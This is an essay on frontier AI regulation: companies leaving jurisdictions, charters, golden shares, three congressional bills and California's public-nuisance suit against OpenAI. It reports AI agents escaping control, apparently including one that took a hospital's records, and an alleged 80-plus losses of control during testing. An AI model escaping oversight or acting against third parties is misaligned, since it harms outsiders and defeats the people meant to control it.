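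Some economists defend this kind of competition because investors will pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, and the lower share price hurts its managers. Tesla's shareholders also voted for the move. That defence works for people who trade with the company, but not for outsiders such as a hospital that loses its records to an escaped AI agent. The hospital never bought anything from the agent's developer, so it can't respond to bad rules by paying less.

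Technology companies don't always want governments to compete. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry trade group, argued in December for one national AI standard. He warned that conflicting rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. That may be true of small firms, but a single standard would also end the experiments that make competition between states attractive.

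### Who gets to leave, and who gave consent?

A company's owners and managers decide whether it exits. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that many companies govern people who have no say. She holds that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who take the orders have no right to a say in how it is run. Most American employers fit this description, since they can dismiss workers for almost any reason, sometimes including what the workers say in their free time.

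Anderson rejects the usual reply that workers can resign. She argues that nobody would excuse a dictator on the grounds that his subjects could emigrate. Leaving can also be expensive. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the demand. Anderson wants workers to be able to leave more easily, but she thinks they also need legal rights and a share in decisions.

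Her argument applies less well to a chatbot's customers, who can switch suppliers in an afternoon, than to people whose employer, hospital or tax office has chosen a model for them. These people are subject to the developer's rules without being its customers.

David Ciepley, an American political theorist, goes further in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013). He argues that a business corporation is more than a private arrangement between its owners. Shareholders cannot withdraw their money at will and are not liable for the firm's debts, and their personal creditors cannot seize its assets. Investors could negotiate some of these terms with a bank, but not with a stranger whom the company might one day injure. Only a state can grant such protection, so Ciepley sees the corporation as a chartered body with delegated powers, somewhat like a town.

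On this view no corporation can be fully independent of states, because one that re-domiciles asks another government for the same privileges. But Ciepley's argument does not show which conditions a government may attach to those privileges. Every incorporated corner shop also has limited liability, and this hardly entitles officials to run it. The special case for regulating frontier developers has to rest on the harm they could do and on how many people depend on them.

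Leaving is easiest to defend when a government is retaliating against a particular company, and hardest when the company is escaping a rule that protects other people who cannot move. A single exit may escape both retaliation and protective rules. A developer that left the United States to escape an arbitrary order would also escape any sensible safety law that Congress passed later, except where that law applied to products sold in the United States.

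### Rules for large companies

States can limit the harm from exit by choosing rules that are hard to avoid. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), proposes regulating the companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models or uses. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

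They think that training computation is a poor way to identify dangerous models. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly trained with less computation than the threshold in a California bill of that year. A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them. Some risks, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, come from the company and not from any model.

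A developer can avoid some rules by keeping a model in-house or training it slightly below a limit, but it would find a billion dollars of spending much harder to hide from its accountants and investors. A small firm that cheaply copies a dangerous model would still escape rules based on spending, so the spending threshold would have to fall as training became cheaper.

### Charters and utility duties

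Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to bring back the charter. Under her proposal, any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

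The renewal date would give Congress regular leverage, as renewal dates once gave Parliament over the East India Company, but AI companies could concentrate their lobbying around it. If hospitals and ministries relied on a developer by then, Congress could hardly refuse renewal, so it would need smaller penalties that it was willing to use. The proposal is still a framework with no bill text, and it does not define "AI company".

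Public-utility law restricts withdrawal directly. A utility usually has to serve everyone on fair terms and cannot stop without permission. From 1920, for example, American railways needed federal approval to abandon a line. The rule protected towns that had no other transport, but it also forced railways to keep running unprofitable lines. Congress relaxed it after several large railways went bankrupt in the 1970s.

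Requiring AI developers to give notice before cutting off a hospital or a government agency looks useful and fairly easy to meet. A general duty to serve everyone would be riskier. Developers refuse some customers for good reasons, and such a duty could legally entitle the Pentagon to the "all lawful uses" that Anthropic had refused to grant in a contract.

### Public shares and public computers

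A state can also gain influence over a company by holding shares in it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which carries veto rights. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its legal seat to another country or transfer jobs abroad. A similar share in an AI developer would let the government block most forms of exit without any new law. But there are no published criteria for using the veto, and a president could use it for favours. If the government also held ordinary shares, as it has in the chipmaker Intel since 2025, it would profit from the company it was supposed to regulate.

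Governments can also own computers, which makes a company's departure less harmful to the country it leaves. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents a public computing cluster as one purpose of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. The law only set up a group to plan the cluster, and building it depends on money from the legislature.

Scale limits what public computing can do. In 2025 the European Union announced plans for up to five partly public "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have at most about half a million chips, while Woodruff's estimate for a single frontier developer is in the millions. Public computers of that size could support university research and keep essential services running on openly available models, but they could not replace a leading developer. Most of their chips would still come from Nvidia.

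### Agreements among states

If every suitable country applied the same rules, a company would gain little by moving. The global minimum tax is the most ambitious recent attempt to set such common rules. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country.

The design did not rely on every country joining. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, its home state may collect the other 10% needed to reach the 15% minimum, or €10 million. If the home state does nothing, other countries where the company operates may collect the money. The low-tax country then gives up revenue without reducing the company's total tax.

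On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. The previous administration had committed to it, but Congress had never passed a law to carry it out. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. A wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption in January 2026.

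The minimum tax remains in force elsewhere, and American companies still pay any top-up tax a host country charges on profits earned there. But the backstop failed against the United States, the one home state strong enough to retaliate. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since most of the leading developers are based there.

A badly tested AI model might endanger a country's own citizens in a way that low company taxes do not, so governments' incentives to loosen AI rules differ from their incentives to cut taxes. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Industries rarely make such requests, but no government has yet promised to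 use these tools.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
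|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Testing, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or external use |
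| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It combines a computing threshold with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, and the heaviest fall on companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are about five such companies. It also notes that officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

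The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

Several parts of the July text would make exit harder. It covers a developer's internal use of a model, while the EU AI Act is unclear on whether it does. An emergency order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would normally extend to new models trained largely on the banned one. A company could not escape an order by transferring the model to a Swiss parent, although American officials would struggle to enforce it if the staff and computers had also left the country.

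Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, which would in effect put the Trump administration's informal approach into law.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so the hospital with the stolen records could sue. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Celeste Maloy of Utah is its only Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in AI. Its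 limits on research would also give developers more reason to move than rules on sales would.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain because Trump can still veto them.

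### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress to act, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state relies on two old and general kinds of law. It alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

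The complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

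California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. Courts can count far more violations, for instance by treating each misleading message as one. Counting this way led to a penalty of about $302 million in an earlier case over pelvic implants. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court order changing how the company tests its models. The order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

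California had a lot to lose by suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, though the risk may have seemed smaller because OpenAI had promised him a year earlier that it would stay in California.

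Moving to Texas would not end OpenAI's liability for what it did in California. The move could protect future testing from a California nuisance claim, but the claim about misleading the public would be harder to escape while Californians used ChatGPT.

### When the government abuses its powers

A government can also use the tools that keep a company under control to punish a critic. A president with a golden share or a licensing office could demand that a developer change its models' political answers or serve the security agencies without conditions. Informal pressure can be enough. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". The risk of such abuse is a serious argument for keeping exit possible.

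The alternative is to limit the powers themselves. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model by provisional order if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days. To renew it, the secretary would have to make a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court.

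These limits are much better than the letter Anthropic received in June, but except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, it seems no court would ever decide whether it had been justified. A developer that earns most of a model's income in the model's first six months could lose a quarter of that period to such an order.

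The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that broke this rule, but an official could argue that the rule did not apply because the action had a different reason, such as spying by a foreign army. The rule could also conflict with a separate bill by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

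Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by stopping presidents from dismissing them without cause. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Supreme Court ended such protections in June 2026. The July bill would not even have given its main AI regulator a fixed term, a budget or the power to demand documents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an earlier draft would have taken the more modest step of ordering a study of how officials informally pressure AI companies to censor speech.

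Leaving stronger state laws in force gives some protection against a federal regulator that goes easy on its friends, because a president cannot dismiss California's attorney general. It does not protect a developer from a federal regulator that wants to punish it. A developer in that position needs a court that can act within days, but the July bill would keep most complaints out of court for up to six weeks.
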